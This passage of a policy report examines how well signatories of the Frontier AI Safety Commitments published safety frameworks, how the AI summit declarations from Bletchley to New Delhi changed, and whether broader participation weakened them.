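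Dependence on the United States has not kept these governments from disagreeing with it so far. The UAE relies on American chips as heavily as any of them, yet it signed a call for mandatory testing while the US government was relying on voluntary access. Canada went further in August 2026, when it let tariff talks with Washington collapse. Carney said that American demands to limit Canada's new trade alliances were among the reasons. The United States put a 50% tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada matched it. The UAE gave up much less by signing the call, so its signature doesn't show what it would do if Washington objected.

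South Korea has more to bargain with, since American companies need its memory chips as much as it needs their processors. Brookings advises against using this dependence as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Washington might still hesitate to punish a supplier it can't easily replace.

### How close their models are to the frontier

South Korea's best model, Motif 3, scored 47 in August 2026 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. OhmyNews reports that this was 16 points behind the world's best, down from 19 in January. By this measure, Motif 3 had about 75% of the leader's score, well short of the 95% target. The government dropped the model's developer, also in August. Only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40, so the UAE's own models are further behind.

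If severe risks appear first in the most capable models, promises from Korean and Emirati developers make little difference to the next such risk. Leicht told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser degree, China that "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". But a model's score on a general index doesn't show whether it poses a particular danger. A model 16 points behind could still give a novice useful help with a pathogen.

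Motif 3 also ranked about sixth in the world among open-weight models. If a Korean developer eventually publishes a model that matches the hacking skills of Mythos, which alarmed banks, criminals anywhere could use it.

South Korea's new programme aims to catch up with the Chinese open models that worry people most, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. If it succeeds, the country will have a developer whose promises matter for severe risks. The government will choose the companies and own part of the investment, so it could require them to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to get funding, before the first model exists.

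## What companies outside the United States did after signing

Requiring companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments before they receive public money helps only if signatories keep their promises. The easiest promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By December 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, but only three of the nine from other countries had.

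That is a disappointing result, given the geographic breadth the Seoul organisers were proud of. The UK government singled out two signatories near the top of its announcement, Zhipu AI of China and TII of the UAE, but neither was among the three.

### Which signatories published a safety framework

The table combines two sources. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which signatories had and had not published a framework by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers and includes what each reported about testing its flagship model. Zhipu AI now calls itself Z.ai.

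| Signatory | Home country | Safety framework | Tests for severe risks on a recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Canada | Published | Not in the Index |
| G42 | UAE | Published | Not in the Index |
| Naver | South Korea | Published | Not in the Index |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Only for AI on its devices | Not in the Index |
| TII | UAE | None | Not in the Index |
| Mistral AI | France | None | None reported for Mistral Large 3 |
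| Z.ai | China | None | No details reported for GLM-5 |
| MiniMax | China | None | Not in the Index |
| 01.AI | China | None | Not in the Index |
| American signatories | United States | 9 of 11 published | Detailed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, partial at xAI |

Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. MiniMax and 01.AI have a better excuse for missing it, because they joined only three days before the Paris summit. But Nvidia and Magic AI joined the same day, and both had frameworks on METR's list by the end of 2025.

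Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its own devices, and METR does not count it among the frameworks for severe risks. A model small enough for a phone is unlikely to help anyone design a pathogen, so the framework may suit Samsung's products, but it does not specify what Samsung would do if it built a much larger model. Of the two American exceptions, IBM also gave only a partial answer, a summary of its existing practices, and Inflection AI had published nothing.

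Executives' statements in May 2024 were a poor guide to what their companies did next. Cohere published a framework and Z.ai did not, although Z.ai's chief executive had sounded more enthusiastic. In the UK government's announcement, Zhang Peng of Z.ai called it "imperative" to develop robust safety measures. Aidan Gomez of Cohere wanted companies to consider all risks but concentrate on the most likely problems, and he welcomed the attention to disinformation, data security and bias.

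Zhang also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He is the only corporate leader from the nine companies in the Index to have signed it. His signatures suggest that he cares about safety, but outsiders have learned little from them about how his company decides whether to release a model.

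### What the American frameworks contain

The Future of Life Institute summarises the frameworks of five American signatories. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's list also includes harmful manipulation. Meta covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, while xAI groups its risks under malicious use and loss of control.

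The companies set very different thresholds for harm. In a March 2026 compliance document, Anthropic counts a risk as large-scale if one incident could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people by poisoning a town's water supply would be above Anthropic's threshold but well below OpenAI's.

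Outsiders can at least see this difference and debate it. Z.ai, Mistral and TII have not publicly set any limits that outsiders could examine in the same way.

### Which tests developers reported

The signatories promised to publish a framework and to test their models. The Institute's researchers looked for reported tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or misaligned behaviour, and manipulation.

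One of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.5 gives a useful result because readers can tell whether the model knows more than people who do such work. The model answers questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments, with three questions on each of 52 procedures that experts wrote. Twelve scientists with doctorates took the same test, and a scientist at the 80th percentile got 36.4% of the answers right.

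Z.ai reported much less about GLM-5. It gave no details of any biological or chemical tests, and its only result in the other areas was a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests how well a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic also runs CyberGym, but it judges overall risk by combining the result with other evidence, such as attempts to exploit the Firefox browser and a simulated attack on a corporate network run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Z.ai presented its score as a measure of ability and did not say what score it would find concerning.

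(Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks either. OpenAI's does.)

Mistral reported no tests in any of the five areas for Mistral Large 3. The American company xAI reported some results for Grok 4.1 on weapons, cyberattacks and deception, but none on automated AI research. It also did not say which level of risk the model had reached. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether a company has applied the framework it published.

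None of the nine companies, including the most thorough, had run a controlled trial on its current flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm. None had independent experts check its safety evaluations either. Google DeepMind, for example, used outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they ran their own tests and did not audit the company's results.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

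The Institute has published four editions of its Index. For the July 2026 edition, its staff used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey to gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The Institute converted their grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

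Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. All four are American signatories with published frameworks. xAI, another such signatory, scored 0.65, partly because of reported harms from its Grok chatbot.

The four companies from outside the United States are a better test of whether signing made a difference, because only two of them signed at Seoul.

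| | Z.ai | Mistral | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C− | F | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | F | D− | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D | D− | D | D− |

Z.ai's grades are almost the same as Alibaba's, and Mistral's are almost the same as DeepSeek's, though only one company in each pair signed. The two signatories average about 0.6 and the two non-signatories 0.67, a difference far too small to be meaningful. In the previous edition, Z.ai had a D and Alibaba a D−, so the signatory, Z.ai, has since lost its small lead.

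The method should have slightly favoured the signatories. A Seoul signature is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The Institute also says that companies without a framework got some credit for having signed safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic". Z.ai and Alibaba did better than the other two on frameworks partly because reviewers credited their dedicated safety teams.

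These grades are only a rough guide. The experts worked mostly from public documents, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing about it looks much like one that doesn't test. Answering the survey may have helped Z.ai a little, since Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it. The Institute also let each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator. The 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is therefore too small to be meaningful, though the two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek is hard to explain by these limitations.

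The Institute also rated companies out of 10 on their policies for protecting employees who report problems. These policies matter especially for voluntary promises because signatories judge their own compliance, so employees may be the only people who know when a company has broken its word. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Mistral and Alibaba got 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai got 0, though Z.ai had skipped that part of the survey.

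### How good the published frameworks are

Cohere, G42 and Naver published the frameworks they had promised. Publishing a framework doesn't make it good, and METR says listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers and gives them a median score of 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the twelve would score 54%. Many of the commitments are so vague that outsiders cannot predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

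A company with a typical score could triple it by copying the best parts of all twelve frameworks. Even then, it would earn only 54% of the marks.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar weaknesses in the American frameworks. Few thresholds are numerical, so a reader can't tell which test result would trigger stronger safeguards. It is often unclear who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group, and xAI does not say who decides. Four of the leading companies, including Anthropic, have also weakened their earlier promises to pause.

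A signatory can therefore meet the Commitments' deadline with a document that requires very little of it, which makes the six missing frameworks harder to excuse.

### What signing changed

Some of the frameworks would exist without the Seoul summit. According to METR, companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before the summit. The version history in METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's first one to that month. OpenAI also had a framework before the summit. The Seoul deadline is a plausible reason that most of the other ten companies with frameworks wrote theirs.

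Among the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's Index, a company's home country perfectly predicts whether it has a framework, and knowing whether it signed at Seoul does not improve the prediction. All five American companies signed and have a framework. None of the four companies from other countries has one, though two of them signed. Five of the seven signers have a framework and neither non-signer does, which seems to support the idea that signing works, but both non-signers are also from outside the United States.

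The Index includes no American developer that refused to sign, and such a company would be the most useful comparison. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the American companies' record comes from signing and how much comes from everything else they share, such as laws, investors and critics.

Adding the signatories outside the Index strengthens the comparison a little. Three of the nine signatories outside the United States published a framework, while the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not. If signing made no difference and each of these companies had a one-in-three chance of publishing, there would still be a 44% chance (2/3 × 2/3) that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek would publish one. The evidence is therefore about as consistent with signing having no effect as with signing having helped.

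Alibaba and DeepSeek are also imperfect examples of companies that made no promise, because both signed the Chinese industry commitments. If the Seoul text inspired those commitments, as Singer thinks, the summit may have influenced companies that didn't sign at Seoul, and comparing signatories with non-signatories would understate its effect. The effect can't have been large, though, since neither company has published a framework.

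#### Domestic law

Laws may explain more of American companies' record than the summit does. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large frontier AI developers to report on catastrophic risks when they release a model. The Future of Life Institute observed that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

Anthropic's compliance document is the clearest evidence of this. Its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion match the definition of catastrophic risk in the three state laws. In its older voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something much worse, such as a threat to human survival. The company wrote a separate document with a lower threshold because legislators had set one. Nothing in the Seoul text required it to do so.

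The states have also started to deal with the lack of outside checks. From 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. No signatory promised anything like this at Seoul.

Law is a weaker explanation for Naver's framework, which METR had already listed a month before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect. Naver may have been preparing for the Act, but Samsung faced the same law and published only its framework for devices.

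#### Customers and suppliers

G42 and TII, the two Emirati signatories, signed on the same day and work under the same laws, but only G42 published a framework. G42 had Microsoft and American chip suppliers to reassure. TII gives its Falcon models away, and people can download them without asking about its safety policy.

Z.ai had less to gain from publishing a framework after the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, a month before the deadline. The department said the company was helping to modernise China's military, which Z.ai disputed. The listing cut Z.ai off from American technology eight months after it had signed a safety agreement alongside nine American companies. Publishing a framework would probably not have reversed the decision, and the company may have concluded that Western goodwill was no longer worth the effort. The timing is the only evidence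 for this, and the blacklist cannot explain why MiniMax and 01.AI published nothing.

Mistral's customers may also have other priorities. Defence work brings in 10–15% of its revenue, and its buyers include the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, which want control over their own systems. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that how such customers deploy its models is "not our business". He was talking about military use, but the remark is awkward for a company that promised at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not make acceptable.

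#### Imitation

Companies may have published frameworks because their competitors had. By early 2025, an American developer without one was beginning to stand out, but a Chinese developer was not, since none of its domestic rivals in the Index has one even now. This would explain why whether a company published depends so closely on its country.

Imitation has done more to get companies to publish than to improve what they publish. If they had copied one another's best ideas, the median score would be much closer to 54% than to 18%.

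This suggests that signing helped most when a company already had another reason to publish. The Seoul commitments gave such companies a deadline and a rough outline to follow. Signing seems to have done little for companies whose governments, customers and rivals were not asking for a framework.

Brian Tse, founder of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, was more hopeful in May 2024. He said in the UK government's announcement that the Commitments "hold frontier AI developers accountable". Z.ai has since broken its promise, and so far the only visible consequence has been poor marks from a campaign group.

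### The defence of companies that did not publish

Companies without a framework can argue that they are too small to write one, that their models are not dangerous enough to need one, or that domestic rules already cover the same risks.

#### Smaller companies

A start-up can't afford a testing programme like Anthropic's, in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.7. A small company can reasonably test less, but it should still say what it would test and when. It could adapt METR's example framework for developers that have not reached the frontier.

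Company size is also a poor predictor of who published. Cohere and Magic AI did, while Samsung and IBM, which are far larger, did not. Alibaba did not publish either, but it had never promised to.

#### Models behind the frontier

The argument that the Commitments cover only frontier models is strongest for Samsung and TII. Mistral may also be able to use it. Mistral is the only European developer in the Index, and the Institute wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, so its inclusion may not mean that its models are frontier models.

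It does not work well for Z.ai. The Institute chose companies partly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, and the experts who spoke to DW thought GLM-5.2 was close to the American models on some tests. Z.ai also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so it needs to decide beforehand what it would refuse to release.

A company behind the frontier would also give up little by promising restraint. If TII is sure that Falcon cannot help anyone build a weapon, it loses nothing by stating the test result that would change its mind.

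#### Rules at home

The Institute's researchers gave the experts a guide to Chinese law to keep them from judging Chinese companies by American norms. The researchers suggest that Chinese developers may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government tells them what it expects.

Chinese developers have to register their algorithms, assess a service's security before launch and label AI-generated content. Officials can suspend a service or, under the wider set of laws, fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The government's technical standards are often officially voluntary, but companies treat them as binding because regulators use them to decide whether a company has obeyed the law.

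However, these rules mostly deal with different risks from the Seoul text. The Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks or says how to assess them. The nearest documents are drafts or guidance:

- A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication as potentially high-risk capabilities. It then narrows the required tests to cyberattacks.
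- The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular tests for loss of control and safeguards against misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is not legally enforceable.
- A Shenzhen regulation requires companies to assess high-risk AI before using it, without saying which risks to assess. It does not cover Z.ai in Beijing or Alibaba and DeepSeek in Zhejiang.

Z.ai can therefore say that its government checks its products for illegal content and handling of personal data more closely than the US government checks OpenAI's, but it can't say the same about whether GLM-5 could help someone make a pathogen. The Institute's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected their regulators' work, and one described leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity".

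Mistral has a stronger case because it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers much the same topics as the Seoul text in more detail. Under the code, companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also set measurable thresholds and use up-to-date testing methods. Mistral may have given European regulators unpublished documents, in which case it could be managing its risks better than its grades suggest.

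If Mistral had shared its safety framework only with regulators in Brussels, it would still have broken its promise at Seoul to publish it. The exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets don't cover a whole framework. A hospital in Lagos that downloads a Mistral model can't see what the company tells Brussels. Neither can Mistral's competitors, who might be more willing to limit themselves if they could see that Mistral had.

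Z.ai could fix much of this quickly. It already runs at least one of the tests that Anthropic uses, and the Institute's reviewers credited it with a safety team and some useful preparations for incidents. It would mainly have to decide which test results are too dangerous and state this before it releases its next model.

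## Whether wider participation weakens what is agreed

Z.ai has to set its own risk thresholds because governments have never agreed on common ones. At Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries planned to work out shared thresholds. About twice as many countries endorsed the Paris statement, and about three times as many endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but neither text mentions thresholds.

How much a summit text requires seems to depend more on which governments have to accept it than on how many do. Political scientists describe a trade-off between an agreement's breadth, which is how many parties it covers, and its depth, which is how much it requires of them. The summit texts fit this trade-off only loosely.

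### The case for starting small

Many international organisations begin with a few members and expand later. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that this can be a rational strategy. The states that most want to cooperate agree on strict rules first, then admit others as they become willing to follow them.

In a hypothetical example, eleven governments are discussing how many weeks developers must spend testing a model before release, and every member has to apply the same rule. One government would accept up to ten weeks, another up to nine, and so on down to the last, which would accept none.

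| Members | Longest test a majority accepts | Longest test everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 5 weeks | 0 weeks |
| The five keenest | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume that members vote. But at a summit, a government that dislikes a declaration can refuse to sign it, so a host who wants every signature has to write something that the least willing government will accept.

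A stricter rule can lead to less testing in total if fewer countries follow it. With voting, five members testing for eight weeks each do 40 weeks in total, while eleven members testing for five weeks each do 55. If every member has to accept the rule, the five keenest do 30 weeks in total and the full group of eleven does none. The case for starting small is therefore much stronger when every member has a veto.

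The number of members can also be misleading, because the effect of adding a government depends on which one joins. If the five keenest governments, with their six-week rule, admit the sixth keenest, they lose one week of testing. If they admit the least willing government instead, they lose all six weeks.

### Different duties for different members

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replies that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member takes on the same duty. Real agreements often set different duties for different members. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did not require Japan and Canada to emit the same amount, and the Kyoto Protocol set a separate greenhouse gas limit for each member.

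In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each state it invites. An invited state accepts only if doing so is at least as good for it as waiting for another offer. Each member must also prefer complying to cheating, which the others punish by temporarily returning to their old policies.

In his example of five states, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without an agreement and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6.

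| Who joins the treaty | Proposer emits | Each of three other states emits | Largest polluter emits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five states | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |
| All but the largest polluter | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.47 |

When the largest polluter joins the treaty, the three other states cut their own pollution further. They benefit so much from the largest polluter's cut that the proposer can ask more of them without driving them away. The proposer allows itself slightly more pollution in the wider treaty, but total pollution is much lower.

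This is encouraging for anyone who wants a broad AI agreement, but the largest polluter gets the easiest terms because it has the least to lose if there is no treaty. It cuts its pollution by a third, while the three other states cut theirs by 89%. In an AI treaty, the United States or China might accept fairly mild obligations in return for large concessions from everyone else. But Togo has no frontier model to hold back, so it would have to offer something different, such as a promise to buy only tested models.

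The largest polluter would do even better by staying out and letting the others clean up. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that if any invited state refuses, the treaty fails and bargaining starts again. He acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties rarely need every relevant state to ratify them. Summit declarations are even further from his assumption. When the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris, the other governments adopted the statement without them. A future agreement could deal with this free-riding by taking effect only once named governments had joined.

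Governments and companies have already accepted different duties at the summits, though not in the way Gilligan's treaty would require. At Bletchley, the governments recognised that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". At Seoul, each company could set its own thresholds. Under Gilligan's treaty, the members negotiate a specific limit for each state.

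A summit agreement could give every country a duty without letting the weakest one set the standard for all, if it assigned duties according to what each country can do. Governments with frontier developers could require testing, and governments that host large data centres could ask for proof of that testing. The rest could report incidents to a common body.

In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that wider participation weakens first trade agreements among several states, because members of large groups want different things. They expect no such effect in follow-up agreements. If AI is similar, a small group should write the first text on thresholds, and more countries can join later.

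An agreement among a few countries can still cover most of a problem. Gilligan points out that the Montreal Protocol began with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted. Likewise, a deal between the United States and China could cover more of frontier AI than an agreement among eighty countries that left out either of them.

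### The four summit texts compared

The table covers the main text from each summit, using the ministers' statement for Seoul because it had more signatories than the leaders' declaration. IFAD is the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development.

| | Bletchley (2023) | Seoul ministers (2024) | Paris (2025) | New Delhi (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and IFAD |
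| Catastrophic or severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Testing | A responsibility of developers, with government support | Outside evaluation, shared test data and joint guidelines | Not mentioned | Only a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Risk thresholds | None | A plan to identify them | None | None |
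| Deadline | None | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Follow-up | Another summit in 2024 and a research network | A final scientific report before Paris | Other AI meetings in 2025 and a UN dialogue | "Continued cooperation", with no date |

The texts did not become steadily weaker as the list of endorsers grew. The strongest is the second, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which has almost as many endorsers as the first.

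At Bletchley, 28 governments, including China's, signed a declaration that named the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI. This shows that a varied group can agree that AI might be very dangerous, but naming a danger commits a government to little. The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, left most of the responsibility for safety with developers and set no test that a model had to pass.

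The ministers at Seoul were more specific. They named particular severe risks and listed what an assessment might consider, including a model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and the wider system someone might build it into. They also planned to share evaluation datasets.

China took part in the discussions at Seoul but did not sign. The comparison with Bletchley therefore fits the example of the eleven governments, in which a stricter rule becomes possible when one reluctant member leaves. But this is only one comparison, and other things had changed too. Brazil and Ireland were also missing from the list of signatories, and governments had had six more months to think about the subject.

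Having few signatories didn't guarantee a demanding text. Ten countries and the EU agreed to the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which affirmed the importance of cooperating on the science of AI safety. The larger group whose ministers met the next day went further, describing particular dangers and setting a date for threshold proposals.

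By New Delhi, the word "safety" had disappeared from the declaration altogether. The closest the governments came was to note that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. The official list from the AI Impact Summit (2026) includes Russia, Iran and Cuba alongside the United States and its allies. (Brazil, Kenya and South Korea are on it too, which settles whether they signed.)

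The last signatures did not weaken the New Delhi text. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February matches the final version almost word for word, apart from small corrections and the list of names. India then delayed the release by a day to gather as many signatories as possible, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

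This doesn't rule out that wide participation weakened the text. Drafters who want eighty signatures can leave controversial provisions out of the first draft, so nobody needs to demand their removal. Or India may never have wanted thresholds in the text, and the final draft would look the same in both cases.

The separate New Delhi commitment to test models in more languages continued some of this work, but it doesn't involve deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

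### What happened to the Seoul thresholds plan

The British government presented the thresholds plan as a major result. In its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, technology secretary Michelle Donelan said, "For countries, we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe."

The ministers had promised less. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. A government could have kept to that wording by holding one meeting, even if it considered no proposals.

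France and India, the co-chairs in Paris, had a group that could have taken on the work. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, which met for seven months before the summit. That was close to the mix of participants the Seoul ministers had wanted. But the group set out to map the whole field of AI governance, from technical standards to public policy, and safety frameworks were only one of its topics.

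The working group had only two more states than had endorsed the Seoul statement, so its size can't explain why thresholds were dropped from the agenda. The range of subjects had grown much more than the membership. The group had seven months to cover all of AI governance, which left little time to decide how much help with a pathogen an AI model could give before it crossed a threshold.

In Paris, the governments acknowledged the voluntary commitments from earlier summits but did not adopt thresholds or set a new date for doing so. In New Delhi, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which leaves the choice of limits to companies.

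The countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi could not have stopped the original 27 from completing their proposals. Those 27 could have published them separately, just as ten of them had issued their own declaration at Seoul. If they lost interest or disagreed among themselves, the wider summit made it easy for them to drop the plan without announcing it.

The task was also hard, and the ministers acknowledged that they needed more evidence about some risks. The institutes' joint work on Llama later that year showed that a common threshold is of little use without a common test. Governments could still have agreed on the harm they wanted to prevent and left the test for later. California, New York and Illinois did roughly this when they defined catastrophic risk in their laws.

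The September 2026 call from only 20 countries, led by Norway and Finland, brought thresholds back. This supports the advice to start small, but most of the 20 countries have no frontier developer. Much of what they asked for, such as mandatory testing, would therefore fall on companies in other countries, which makes a demanding text easier to write.

### Hosts, Washington and commercial interests

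The hosts' choice of themes explains much of the change. The UK government convened the Bletchley summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, and the declaration that governments wrote there was mostly about that subject. At Seoul, safety was one of three themes and took up six of the thirteen paragraphs about those themes. In New Delhi, "Secure and Trusted AI" was one of seven headings.

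The effects of theme and breadth are hard to separate, however, because a host chooses a programme partly to attract guests. India wanted developing countries to come, and many of their governments had more use for skills and computing power than for a discussion of thresholds for frontier AI. Some of the apparent effect of the theme may therefore come from the breadth of participation. The 2027 summit in Switzerland can partly test this, because the Swiss have put safety back on the programme while inviting participants from around the world.

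The change of US administration came too late to explain the Paris summit's broad approach. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, when the working group had already been meeting for months. The hosts may have softened the statement in the final weeks to win over his government, but the United States still refused to sign.

American influence is easier to see in New Delhi. During the summit, the United States and India also signed a declaration in which they promised an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The main declaration praised voluntary measures led by industry and contained no demands that would conflict with that approach. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

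Kak may be right about whose interests the declaration suits, but her evidence is indirect. The United States could have signed because the text was harmless. Likewise, in the example of the eleven governments, the least willing member's signature is weak evidence of who wrote the rule.

Hosts also have a commercial reason to avoid agreements with demanding terms. Nolan described the week in New Delhi as focused more on investment than on binding commitments. India expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years, and American technology companies announced new projects there during the summit. A host seeking such investment has little wish to confront the same companies over their models.

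A host that wants business can still produce a stronger text, as South Korea did while presenting safety as a selling point. Commercial interest weakens a text mainly when the host thinks strict rules will drive investment away. India seems to have thought so, or at least to have given investment priority.

The hosts' themes fit the record best of these explanations, because the texts changed whenever the programme did. The US government's position limited what it would sign in New Delhi, and India had little reason to push for more because it was seeking investment. The number of signatories probably mattered mostly through the drafters' expectations.

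### A scientific report without national vetoes

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, has involved a similar number of countries without losing its technical content. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated experts to the panel that advises its writers. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support further reports, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

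Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say, so a government cannot remove a paragraph about biological weapons by withholding its consent. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which ties them more closely to the findings but gives each of them a chance to object.

Governments can also accept the AI report without committing to act, because it makes no policy recommendations. It can describe evidence that a model gives useful help with a pathogen without calling for any country to restrict the model. Governments start bargaining hard when someone proposes acting on the evidence.

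The United States declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, although it had backed the previous edition. The report still came out. At a summit, a US refusal might have led the host to rewrite the declaration or given other governments a reason to hesitate. The lack of US backing somewhat reduced the report's political weight, but American readers and developers could still use its findings.

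A similar division of labour might have saved the Seoul plan. Independent experts could have published proposed thresholds whether or not every government agreed, and each government would then have had to decide in public whether to adopt them.

### The military AI summits

Governments have addressed military AI in a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses, in line with the earlier AI summits.

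At the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 90 governments sent representatives and about 60 endorsed a more detailed blueprint that covered issues such as human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not.

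The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended endorsed its text, a set of 20 principles on subjects such as human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not endorse it.

Attendance hardly changed between the second and third summits, but the share of governments that endorsed the text fell from about two-thirds to 41%. This looks like a trade-off between breadth and depth, because the hosts kept specific principles in the text rather than cutting it down until nearly every government could sign. The text was still non-binding, so even a modest increase in detail may deter governments from signing.

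The fall in signatures can't show how much support was lost by adding each principle, because other things had also changed. The Trump administration was less willing than its predecessor to sign such texts, and tension between Washington and its European allies may have made other governments cautious. Governments that refuse to sign can also still cooperate elsewhere. Nine months later, according to Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

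The list of 35 governments from A Coruña is more informative than the list of 87 countries from New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration did not include a testing requirement, so any of the countries that backed it might still reject one. The governments in A Coruña have at least endorsed testing and human responsibility, so a future host knows whom to approach first about stronger commitments.

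## Whether taking part has eased competitive pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, but both have since adopted safety policies that may require less of them if a rival is careless. This suggests that a shared promise may not free developers from worrying about one another. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but for reasons that had more to do with its own models than with its rivals' promises.

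### What eased pressure would look like

Suppose OpenAI finds that a new model would be of real help in cyberattacks, and fixing the problem would take two months. It might release the model anyway, because Google could win its customers in the meantime. If Google also had to hold back a model with the same problem, OpenAI would lose far fewer customers by waiting. So if competitive pressure had eased, a developer would delay a release, or keep a safeguard that costs it money, because its rivals have to do the same.

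A delayed release alone would not show that taking part in the summits has eased competitive pressure, since companies also delay models because of a fault, a new law or a serious accident. Stronger evidence would be several developers holding models back under the same rule, or a company deleting a clause that lets it loosen its safeguards when a rival does. The earlier game of two developers gave little reason to expect either from an agreement without penalties.

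### Anthropic's change of policy

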